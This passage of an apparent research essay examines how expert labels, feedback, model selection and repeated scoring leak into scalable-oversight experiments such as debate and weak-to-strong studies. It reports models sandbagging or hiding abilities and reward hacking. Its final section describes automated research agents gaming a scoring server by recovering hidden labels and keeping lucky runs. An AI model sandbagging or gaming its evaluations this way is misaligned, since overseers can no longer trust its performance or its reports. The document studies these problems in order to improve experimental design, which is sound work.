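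Leakage matters more for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) because its result was positive. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges could not read the story, only the debaters' arguments and the short passages the debaters quoted from it. They were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies, not a significant difference.

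Michael and colleagues took unusual care to prevent some possible leaks. Each judge saw only one question about any story, so nothing they learned about the plot could help them later. Because dishonest debaters often take longer to write, judges did not see either debater's latest speech until both had submitted theirs. But everyone saw the correct answer at the end of each debate. They were shown it because the researchers wanted to know how well debate works once people have adapted to it, and had time to collect only a limited number of debates. The researchers acknowledged that such feedback might not be available when people use debate to supervise AI systems.

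A reasonable argument for this choice is that judges who have never seen a debate will fall for tricks that practised judges would recognise, so an experiment with beginners may underestimate the method. But feedback can teach judges things that are useful only in the experiment. The judges were trying to choose whichever answer QuALITY's question writers had marked as correct, and repeated feedback could teach them how those writers think. It could also teach them the habits of particular debaters, since only 19 people took part and they acted as both debaters and judges. However, participants couldn't see who was arguing until the debate was over.

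The advantage of debate over consultancy is harder to attribute to feedback, because judges received feedback in both conditions. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed the consultancy condition in June. If practice helped judges, it therefore probably helped them at least as much in consultancy, except for lessons that apply only to debates.

### Debates without it

To reduce learning effects, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges no feedback after an initial training phase. They also narrowed the group of judges from 30 to 21 based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions, rather than on accuracy, so the selection didn't require an answer key.

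The debaters were language models that had access to the story. For each argument, the main debater generated 16 versions, and another model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This selection optimised the debaters to win, whether or not they were right, and did not use the correct answers. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate and 78 percent with consultancy, compared with 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two options.

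Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore about 10 points both here and in Michael and colleagues' debates between people, although only Michael and colleagues gave judges feedback throughout. This suggests that debate's advantage doesn't depend on feedback, but the evidence is weak because the experiments differed in many other ways. GPT-4 debaters also showed no advantage in the earlier experiment, even though judges got feedback, so the debaters' skill may matter more.

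Khan and colleagues' judges also provide better evidence of justified confidence than participants who saw the answers. In debates where judges did not interact with the debaters, they gave 65 percent of their verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those verdicts were correct. The judges could therefore tell, to some extent, which of their verdicts were reliable, although nobody told them during the test which were correct. However, they had trained on the same kind of question, whereas Bowman and colleagues proposed practice on a different task. The researchers had also used results from earlier batches to revise the set-up.

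Even a few correct answers might make a judge more accurate. In a side experiment with AI judges, Khan and colleagues added two to four earlier debates, with their correct answers, to the judge's prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about 6 points. Four answers to two-option questions contain only 4 bits of information. The examples also showed the judge what debates look like, so some of the gain may not have come from the answers. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did not benefit.

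More recent experiments have tested judges on questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 on which they already held opinions. Debate helped them more than consultancy did, and they were 70.1 percent accurate with debate. AI judges given human personas reached 78.5 percent. Some people already know what experts think about a subject like this, so their accuracy after a debate means little unless we know what they believed before it.

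*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured those earlier beliefs directly. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for roughly half to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no special training for the task. Each of the 507 participants saw only one debate or consultancy, so they had no later question on which feedback could help them.

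Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, while the change with consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, was not significant. Random guessing between the two options would give about 50 percent, so more than half of the rise with debate could come from judges abandoning mistaken beliefs without recognising the right answer. Confidence also predicted accuracy less well than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Among judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate, 75 percent were correct.

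Using each person only once prevents learning between questions, but it requires a new participant for every judgment. Khan and colleagues got 953 test judgments from 21 people, and this design would have needed 953 people. It also tests only beginners, so it can't measure how well judges would do after the practice that Michael and colleagues wanted them to have.

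## Expert labels, examples and instructions

Experts' answers can also reach the model directly. One baseline in Bowman and colleagues' experiment contains a small leak of this kind. The assistant got 57.2 percent of MMLU questions right with no examples, and 61.9 percent when each question came after five others with their correct answers. They called the five-example baseline "somewhat artificially strong", because the labels came from experts and it might be out of reach without them. They included it because their participants had also seen correct answers.

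The best MMLU baseline also used such examples. This leak strengthened the model that participants had to beat, so their lead looks smaller than it would otherwise. A leak into a baseline can hide a method's benefit but can't make a useless method look beneficial. If participants had pasted five solved questions into their conversations, the leak would have made their lead look larger.

### Format and knowledge

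Five answers to four-option questions contain at most 10 bits of information, and none of them answers the next question, so the source of the extra 4.7 points isn't obvious. The model couldn't lose marks by answering in the wrong form, because the researchers took whichever of the four letters it rated most probable. Examples often help by showing a model what an answer should look like, so that benefit matters less here. The examples may still have shifted the probabilities by making it clear that this was an exam rather than a conversation, which any non-expert could have told the model.

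To separate format from knowledge, researchers could keep the five questions and change only the labels. They would measure accuracy in four conditions:

- no examples
- the five questions with experts' answers
- the five questions with answers from the participants
- the five questions with the experts' answers shuffled among them

Shuffling the answers keeps the format but breaks the link between each question and its answer. The wrong labels might also confuse the model, which would make the experts' answers look more valuable than they are. The participants' own answers are a fairer comparison, since participants could supply them in a real experiment. If accuracy were 61 percent with the participants' answers and 61.9 percent with the experts', expert knowledge would account for only 0.9 of the 4.7 points. Researchers would need to repeat this comparison with many sets of five questions,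 because MMLU participants got 57 percent right without help, so their labels would differ from the experts' on only about two questions in each set.

Burns and colleagues ran something close to this comparison on seven language tasks, giving a strong model five examples labelled either by a weak model or with the true answers. The strong model did worse with the weak model's labels than with the true answers, but improved when the labels came from a stronger supervisor. The correctness of the labels mattered, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining benefit came from format. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples were competitive with fine-tuning on true labels on many tasks.

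### How few demonstrations are enough

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid a model's ability and measured how many good answers it took to restore it. They fine-tuned a capable model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password was an ordinary sentence that described the problem as special. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password, using the model's score with the password as the standard for full recovery.

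The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU questions. In the first three, where answers are long, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. On MMLU, this recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

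Training on 512 good answers from one domain also usually restored performance across all domains, and often did so even when each domain had its own password. A doctor's worked answers could therefore improve a model's answers in other subjects.

Demonstrations from a mediocre model, Llama-7B, were less effective. They raised the locked model's performance above Llama-7B's own, but often left it far below the password score, however many the researchers used. The researchers also trained the locked model on a few samples from the weak model it had learned to imitate. This slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks, so training can have some effect even when the examples contain no expertise, but the effect was too small to explain much of the improvement from good demonstrations.

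Experts' knowledge can reach the model even if they don't write anything. In another experiment, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers trained it on 64 of its best attempts. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code critiques, if the model's initial attempts were sometimes good. A doctor who only marks answers right or wrong could have a similar effect, though she would have to mark up to 32,000 of them. By contrast, up to ten worked examples in the prompt did not unlock the mathematics model. The same material may therefore improve performance much more as training data than in a prompt.

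These counts probably understate how many demonstrations most experiments would need. The researchers had trained the model on the behaviour it was hiding, which may have made that behaviour unusually easy to recover. In a toy task, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned to hide it later. Even so, researchers can't assume that a single expert demonstration in their training data is harmless.

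Experts' demonstrations may not be necessary, however. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studied models trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Only weaker models supervised the attempts to restore full performance. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a moderately weaker supervisor recovered nearly all of the model's ability. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning wasn't enough, but adding reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores without doing the task better.

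This result goes further than Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment with Llama-7B, in which weak demonstrations alone reached a limit. It suggests that strong performance after weak supervision need not mean that expert data leaked in. The result depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. A model that can tell them apart may perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards. Both studies also concern abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden, so neither shows how easily weak supervision would draw out knowledge that a model has never used.

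### Assistants, reward models and rubrics

Participants usually work with an assistant that a company has already trained. If the company paid doctors to write or rate answers, the doctors have already provided some of the supervision that the participants are supposed to provide. A reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, can then apply the doctors' judgment to answers they never saw. Bowman and colleagues' assistant and their best baseline both relied on human ratings. Whether this is a leak depends on who gave the ratings and what they knew about the exam subjects. Burns and colleagues avoided this route by starting from models that had only been pretrained.

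Comparing participants with the model alone partly corrects for this leak, because an assistant that has learned from doctors will also do better by itself. Comparing them with experts does not correct for it, so participants could come close to the doctors' score mainly because other doctors had trained their assistant.

Written instructions to the model can leak expertise, just as an expert's checklist for raters can. For example, an instruction to check a patient's kidney function before recommending a dose would pass on a doctor's knowledge. Bowman and colleagues designed their basic prompt to add no information about the task.

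The effect of an instruction depends on what the model lacks. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a model counted the letters in a list of words correctly 27.3 percent of the time. The best instruction, which told it to read one character at a time and keep a tally, raised this to only 29.8 percent, while training on 39,600 labelled examples raised it to 97.6 percent. The model seems to have lacked a skill that instructions could not supply. A model that has plenty of information about drugs but doesn't take kidney function into account might improve much more with a one-sentence instruction.

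A rubric can have a wider effect than an instruction because researchers may use it to score every attempt during training. If a doctor adds one line about kidney function to a rubric, and researchers use the rubric to score 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, her line can affect 32,000 scores. The amount of text an expert writes is therefore a poor measure of how much she contributed.

### A supervisor trained on the right answers

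Weak-to-strong experiments have a built-in leak, because the weak model usually learns the task from true labels before it supervises the strong model. If those labels had been different, the weak model would have given the strong model different labels too.

Training on the true labels stands in for the supervisor's education. People who oversee an AI system will know something about its task, but a small model used as the supervisor may not even make a meaningful attempt without training on it. We can treat this training as prior knowledge, like what human participants learned at school. The leak then does no harm if the supervisor labels only new examples, the strong model receives no other information from the true labels, and real overseers could get a comparable education.

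Burns and colleagues met the first condition by having the weak model label examples it had not trained on. If it had labelled its own training examples, it could have passed on memorised answers, and its labels would have been more accurate than its test score suggested. Performance gap recovered (PGR) then subtracts the weak model's test score from the score of the strong model trained on its labels.

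The condition about education is harder to meet. The weak model learns from correctly labelled examples of the same task it will supervise. Overseers of a model that outperforms every expert will have no such examples for the hardest cases, though they may have some for easier ones. Burns and colleagues describe a variant closer to this situation, in which supervisors can reliably label only the easy examples.

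A supervisor trained on the truth may also make mistakes that are harder for the strong model to imitate than people's mistakes are. Suppose two supervisors each label 80 percent of claims about drug safety correctly. One makes scattered errors on difficult cases. The other believes that every herbal remedy is safe, so its errors all concern harmful remedies and follow a simple rule that the strong model can easily learn. In initial experiments, Burns and colleagues found that strong models outperformed their supervisors by more when the supervisors' errors were harder to imitate. People have plenty of misconceptions like the one about herbal remedies, so a truth-trained supervisor could make the results look too good even if it is as accurate as they are. One fix Burns and colleagues suggest is to have third-grade children supply the labels.

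On the language tasks, the weak model gave the strong model probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so a 55 percent chance that a claim was true also marked the label as doubtful. The weak model learned when to give such uncertain probabilities partly from training on the true answers, whereas people on an unfamiliar task would have to judge their own reliability without those answers.

Burns and colleagues also used true labels on the strong model, but as a diagnostic. They used these labels to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, to see how clearly the model represented the right answer. The classifier reached 72 percent accuracy on the original model and 78 percent after the model had trained on weak labels. This is evidence that weak supervision made the right answer easier to find inside the model. It doesn't show that weak supervisors could reach 78 percent,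 because the classifier still needed true labels to find the answer.

### What the questions give away

Experts usually write the questions and the answer options, so they can help participants before anyone answers a question. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment knew that exactly one of four options was right. Their strategy of asking the assistant about each option separately worked only because somebody who knew the answer had included it among the options.

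Knowing that exactly one option is right can improve a participant's results considerably. Suppose a model judges any single statement correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. A participant who relies on its verdicts without knowing how many of the four statements are true will judge all four correctly in 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of cases. If she knows that exactly one is true, she can choose the statement the model accepted, guessing when it accepted several or none, and will be right 62 percent of the time. The 21-point gain comes from the question format and requires no further knowledge of the subject.

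David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. It shows how much expert work can go into a question. A specialist wrote each question with four options, other specialists in the field tried to answer it and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it. Then three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with web access. The strictest version of the set includes only questions that the checking experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

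This makes GPQA a good source of tasks that separate experts from non-experts. But its questions are clearer than the ones future overseers will face, because experts have removed much of the ambiguity and made sure that the answer choices include a defensible one. For example, a patient who asks a model about chest pain has no list of four diagnoses that is guaranteed to include the correct one.

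Keeping only the questions that non-experts missed also exaggerates how badly non-experts do. If non-experts had a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and researchers kept only the questions that at least two of three people missed, the recorded accuracy on those questions would be 25 percent. New participants working without a model would still get 50 percent right. If researchers compared the old record with the accuracy of new participants who used a model, they would credit the model with 25 percentage points it hadn't contributed, so the people working without the model should also be new. Participants also shouldn't know about the filter, because they could use it as a hint that the most tempting option is wrong.

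Researchers are usually allowed to use expert data to choose a task, but that allowance doesn't cover these cases, because the options help participants to answer. Some filters are less visible. For example, Burns and colleagues converted their language tasks to two-way choices and approximately balanced the classes, which requires the true labels. Anyone told this could infer that about half the answers were yes. Researchers can still compare methods if they all get the same questions, but the scores may not carry over to tasks without options.

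### Text from a model that knows more

Researchers sometimes train a model on text that another model wrote, and that text can contain knowledge the participants lack. Burns and colleagues noticed this possibility when they tried to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Ordinary weak supervision usually recovered only about 10 percent of the performance gap. They then trained the strong model first on all the replies, good and bad, without showing it the preferences. This extra step raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had also gone through it.

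The step used no preference labels, but people or stronger models could have written some of the replies, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this might leak information. We can't tell how much of the gain came from any leak, but they suggested collecting replies only from weaker models, which would help to find out.

In that case the useful information was visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a less obvious route, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't just numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when the researchers passed data from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

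Researchers have since disagreed about when this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, their student with the smallest LoRA did name the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. But penalties that kept the additional weights small also strengthened the effect in larger LoRAs, and full fine-tuning could produce it with far more data. LoRA therefore seems to be one of several conditions that encourage the effect, rather than its cause.

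Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Traits pass between base models more readily in a related set-up called phantom transfer, where the teacher answers ordinary instructions. Follow-up studies attribute this to faint traces of the trait that people and AI judges can often find in the text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested, and reports a method that prevents it without harming performance. The strength of the subliminal learning varied widely. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales transferred nearly every time but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all, so a test with one trait can miss the transfer of another.

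Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills, like a liking for owls, can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, removing anything with words about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3 to 44.1 percent at letter counting, and another reached 59.8 percent when the researchers restricted the training to certain parts of both models. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 percent after training on the teacher's answers, about the same as before training.

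In a harder task, the teacher learned to predict the four numbers that a small, randomly generated neural network would produce from four inputs. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher learned the required format, always answering with four whole numbers, which the original model had done only 0.1 percent of the time. But its predictions were no better than giving the average answer every time. The student learned part of the relationship between inputs and outputs only when it also received the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Even then, its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's.

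In a sandwiching experiment, the main concern is the copy of the model that experts have trained as a reference. Transfer is strongest between models that share a base model, as this copy and the participants' copy do. Suppose researchers ask the doctor-trained copy to write polite small talk and use it to make the participants' copy more conversational. Even if they removed every mention of medicine, they could still pass on some of what the doctors taught. Weak-to-strong experiments are less exposed because the supervisor and the student are different sizes and so start from different weights. But models from one family may have more in common than the unrelated models that Dubiński and colleagues tested, so that test doesn't rule out transfer between them.

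A control can measure this leak, which reading the text will not reliably reveal. Dubiński and colleagues had the original model, which had not been trained to count letters, answer the same 11,000 instructions, and trained another student on its answers. That student scored 26.6 percent, so about 17 points of the first student's 44.1 percent came from what its teacher had learned. Researchers who want to use the small talk could run the same comparison between small talk written by the original model and small talk written by the doctor-trained copy.

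## Repeated attempts, model selection and stopping

Experts can influence a result without writing labels, examples or instructions for the model. Suppose researchers try 20 ways of combining lay people's ratings of medical advice. A panel of doctors scores the advice from each resulting model, and the researchers publish the version with the highest score. This is a leak by the causal test, because the researchers would have published a different version if the doctors had held different views about drugs.

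### Learning from verdicts

This leak is hard to avoid because the outer loop is meant to let researchers learn from the experts' verdicts. But the technique that Bowman and colleagues hope to develop has to work "on the first attempt", without any expert verdicts.

A success in the tenth round is therefore weak evidence that the technique meets this standard. Suppose each revision of a technique has a one in five chance of working. Researchers who get ten tries, and learn after each one whether it worked, have an 89 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 20 percent for overseers who have to rely on their first try.

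The conflict is easier to resolve if the standard applies to tasks. Researchers may reasonably collect as many verdicts as they like on some tasks while they develop a method, just as participants may practise on a different task. The first attempt that matters is the one on a task for which the researchers have had no verdicts.

### Stopping at the best score

Burns and colleagues measured the effect of one form of this leak. A strong model trained on a weak model's labels often gets better at the task for a while and then gets worse as it starts to learn the weak model's mistakes, so its score depends heavily on when training stops. When the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, the decline often began well before the end of the first pass through the training examples. With unlimited data, the strong model should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, which would give a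 PGR of zero.

To measure how much early stopping helps, the researchers tested the strong model against the true answers during training and kept the version that scored best. They call this "cheating", since it is impossible on a task without known answers, and they used it only to study how models pick up their supervisors' errors. In reward modeling (predicting which chatbot reply people will prefer), cheating typically raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points, which is large given that ordinary weak supervision recovered about 10 percent. On the language tasks, cheating added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with choosing the stopping point by the weak labels. So stopping by the weak labels seems to have provided about a third of the benefit.

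The size of the leak also depended on the training method. Burns and colleagues tried adding a term to the training objective that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. When the two models differed greatly in size, choosing the stopping point by true answers instead of weak labels added about 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence term. Using true answers to choose the stopping point for both methods would therefore make the comparison unfair, because ordinary training would gain about 10 points more and the confidence term would look less useful than it is.

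Stopping by weak labels is the clean alternative. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open-source models, did this when it repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with Llama 3 8B as the strong model and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor. It divided the data for each task into four parts:

- examples with true answers, to train the weak supervisor
- examples with the supervisor's labels, to train the strong model
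- more examples with the supervisor's labels, to decide when to stop
- examples with true answers, to test the finished models

Under this rule, true answers affect the stopping point only through the supervisor's own training. However, a strong model that has learned to copy its supervisor's mistakes will score well on the third part, so the rule may stop training too late.

EleutherAI compared several settings for some of its alternative methods by how well they predicted the true answers, which is a leak. The alternatives still did not consistently improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training. Using the true answers to choose settings could only have made the alternatives look better, so the leak does not undermine this negative result.

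Other papers report much higher figures. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) improved both the weak labels and the questions, and report a PGR of up to 100 percent on some models. This is the best of several results, since they tested three model families on two sets of mathematics problems. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know which labels the researchers used to choose the stopping point and settings, because the stopping point alone could add 15 points on Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

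### The luckiest of twenty

Part of the benefit of cheating is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Burns and colleagues note that their best scores may slightly overstate the models' accuracy for this reason.

A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 20 methods are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 75 percent, and researchers test each one on 100 questions:

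- standard error of one score = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 4.3 points
- expected lead of the highest of 20 scores over the true accuracy ≈ 1.87 standard errors ≈ 8 points

The winner will score about 83 percent even though it is no better than the others. If the weak score is 65 percent and the ceiling is 85 percent, its PGR will appear to be about 0.9 when it is really 0.5. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points and the winner's score is only about 2.6 points too high.

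This calculation treats the 20 scores as independent. If all the methods answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises every score together, so chance produces smaller differences between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the winner's lead would fall from 8 points to a little under 6.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a general limit on this bias. They define it as the average difference between the reported score of the chosen method and its true value. For questions that a method gets either right or wrong, their result becomes:

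bias ≤ √(I / 2n)

Here n is the number of questions, and I is the mutual information between the scores and the choice, which measures how strongly the choice depends on chance variation in the scores. I is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

If researchers always pick the highest-scoring of 20 equally good methods, I = ln 20, or about 3 nats. With 100 questions, the limit on the bias is √(3/200), or about 12 points. The actual bias was 8 points. The limit is higher because it has to cover every possible accuracy and every way of choosing.

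The value of the formula is that researchers can apply it to messier ways of choosing:

- If they settle on a method before seeing any scores, I is zero and so is the bias.
- If they choose at random among the five highest of the 20 scores, I falls to ln 4 and the limit to about 8 points.
- If one method is far better than the rest, it will win whatever the chance variation, so I is close to zero.

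The formula also gives an upper limit on the bias from an outer loop, even without a record of how the researchers used the verdicts. Suppose a panel gives only a pass or a fail in each of ten rounds, on the same 1,000 questions. The ten verdicts contain at most 10 bits (6.9 nats) of information, so the final score can be too high by at most about 6 points on average, however the researchers responded to each verdict.

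Detailed scores are more dangerous because researchers can design each new attempt around the results of earlier ones. The figure of ln 20 assumed that all 20 methods existed before anyone saw a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show what can happen otherwise, using a competition in which entrants submit lists of yes-or-no answers and see how many are correct. An entrant submits many random lists, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote. With 400 lists and 4,000 questions, the best single list would score about 52 percent by luck, while the combined list would score about 57 percent. The combined list's true accuracy is still 50 percent, because the answers were random.

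Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reports the general finding that limiting the information revealed by early stages of an analysis also limits the bias in later stages. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) builds on Russo and Zou's approach to derive similar limits for learning algorithms, including sequences of algorithms that each use the output of earlier ones.

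### What fresh questions leave in place

The standard remedy for a lucky score is to retest the winning method on fresh questions. In the example of the 20 equal methods, this would remove the 8 extra points. But an expert's verdicts can also improve a method for real, and that improvement remains on fresh questions.

Suppose ten of the 20 methods have a true accuracy of 70 percent and the other ten have 80 percent. The doctors mark enough answers for the researchers to tell the two groups apart, and the researchers publish one of the better methods. Testing it on fresh questions confirms that its accuracy is 80 percent. Without the doctors' marks, the researchers would have had to choose blindly and would have got 75 percent on average, so the other 5 points came from the doctors.

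The published method may even contain medical knowledge that none of the raters had. If the lay raters wrongly believe that every herbal remedy is safe, a version of the method that happens to ignore their ratings of herbal remedies will score well, and the researchers will keep it.

Russo and Zou's formula does not cover this effect because it measures only how far the choice depends on noise, which would not reappear if someone collected the data again. It leaves out the true signal because ordinary data analysis is supposed to extract as much of that as possible. In a sandwiching experiment, however, participants are not supposed to have the signal in the experts' answers. A single bit, such as whether to trust the raters on herbal remedies, can barely inflate a score on 1,000 questions above the true accuracy, but it can raise the true accuracy by many points.

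To expose absorbed expertise, researchers have to try the method on a held-out task, meaning a whole task on which nobody has tried any version of the method. Ignoring ratings of herbal remedies will not help with questions about contract law. But if the researchers had learned from the doctors' marks to ask the model every question in several different ways, that lesson might help with contracts too. If it does, it would be reasonable to credit it to the method, because future overseers could learn it in the same way from tasks with known answers.

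### The reusable holdout

Researchers often want to check their progress many times without writing new questions each time. A holdout is a set of labelled examples that they keep back for such checks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets people use the same holdout over and over. The researchers can examine a training set freely, but they can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. They choose a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget of corrections. The algorithm then works as follows:

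1. It calculates a method's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than the tolerance, it returns the training accuracy. The researchers learn only that this figure was about right.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and takes one correction off the budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

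The algorithm also adds noise to the tolerance. The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single example in the holdout, so researchers can't gradually fit their methods to those examples. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples each. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed related to the labels in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. Its true accuracy could only be 50 percent, but it scored over 63 percent on both sets. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the tolerance of the true accuracy. In a second test, 20 attributes were slightly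 related to the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The training accuracy serves only as a first guess, and Dwork and colleagues point out that the guess could come from anywhere. In a sandwiching experiment, it could come from the participants, who would state how accurate they believe their model is and receive a correction only if they are badly wrong. This would also test whether their confidence is justified. But each reply would depend on the experts' answers, so the participants could no longer count as having reached that confidence on their own.

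### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions many times and see a score after each. It publishes a new score only when an entrant has clearly improved:

1. It remembers the entrant's best published score so far.
2. It scores each new submission privately.
3. If the new score beats the old best by more than a fixed margin, it rounds the new score to a multiple of the margin and publishes it.
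4. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

Suppose the margin is 1 point and the best published accuracy is 75 percent. Submissions that score 73 and 75.8 both get the reply "75", so the entrant can't tell which was better. A submission that scores 76.4 gets the reply "76". Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, the published score can rise only a limited number of times, however many submissions the entrant makes.

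With k submissions and n questions, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, an entrant who combines random lists can produce an error that grows with √(k / n), much faster in k. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin by a rough significance test, so organisers don't have to choose it. In their simulation of the attack, this version's score for the combined list was only slightly biased, while the score on an ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong.

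Blum and Hardt then used the Ladder to recalculate the results of a real competition on the contest site Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings were nearly the same as the original ones. Scores had not been inflated much in the first place, which is evidence that repeated attempts are not always a serious problem. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who check only whether their latest attempt is well ahead of their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule. Many careful researchers may do the same.

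Thresholdout and the Ladder both limit how far scores drift from the truth, but neither prevents experts' knowledge from entering a method. The Ladder withholds some of that knowledge, since researchers learn nothing about the differences between unsuccessful attempts. However, it still reports every clear improvement, and those verdicts are the most useful for making a method actually better. Thresholdout may even increase absorption. By making it statistically safe to check thousands of versions against the doctors' answers, it could help researchers find the one that ignores ratings of herbal remedies.

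### Researchers that never tire

These problems are more pressing with automated researchers, which can make far more attempts than people. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels and reached a PGR of 0.97. The weak and strong models again had to predict which chatbot reply people preferred.

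The researchers removed all true labels for the training and test data from the agents' workspaces. To have its predictions scored, an agent had to send them to a separate server, which returned the PGR. This rules out the simplest leak, reading the labels directly, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, and each score depended on the true labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was therefore "essentially" a validation set, which is data used to choose between versions of a method.

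True labels influenced the agents' work in several ways:

- **Choosing lucky runs.** Training involves random choices, so the same method gives slightly different models each time. In an extreme case, an agent trained many such models, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
- **Recovering answers from scores.** Agents worked out the true labels of some test examples from the way the server's scores changed between submissions. Here the agents obtained the experts' answers themselves, though nobody had given them any.
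- **Confirming shortcuts.** On a set of mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak supervisor. On coding problems, agents grouped solutions by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often right.

Agents also ran some of the code against tests to see whether it worked. Real overseers could do this too, without an expert, but we would learn nothing about weak supervision from the resulting PGR. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers tried to patch the set-up.

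Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the experiment, so the result of 0.97 should not be dismissed as cheating. But disqualifying them doesn't remove the effect of ordinary selection. The agents spent 800 hours in total learning from true scores which ideas to keep. Even an honest agent relies on the experts' labels when it drops a method after a poor score and improves another after a good one. The human researchers tuned their methods too, but the agents had much more time to benefit from feedback.

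Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A leaderboard like the Ladder would have hidden small changes in the score, which should have made lucky runs and recovered answers less useful. But the agents also worked in parallel and shared their findings. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. With nine agents on separate accounts, it could need about nine times as many questions as with one. Keeping a single best score for the whole team would be simpler.

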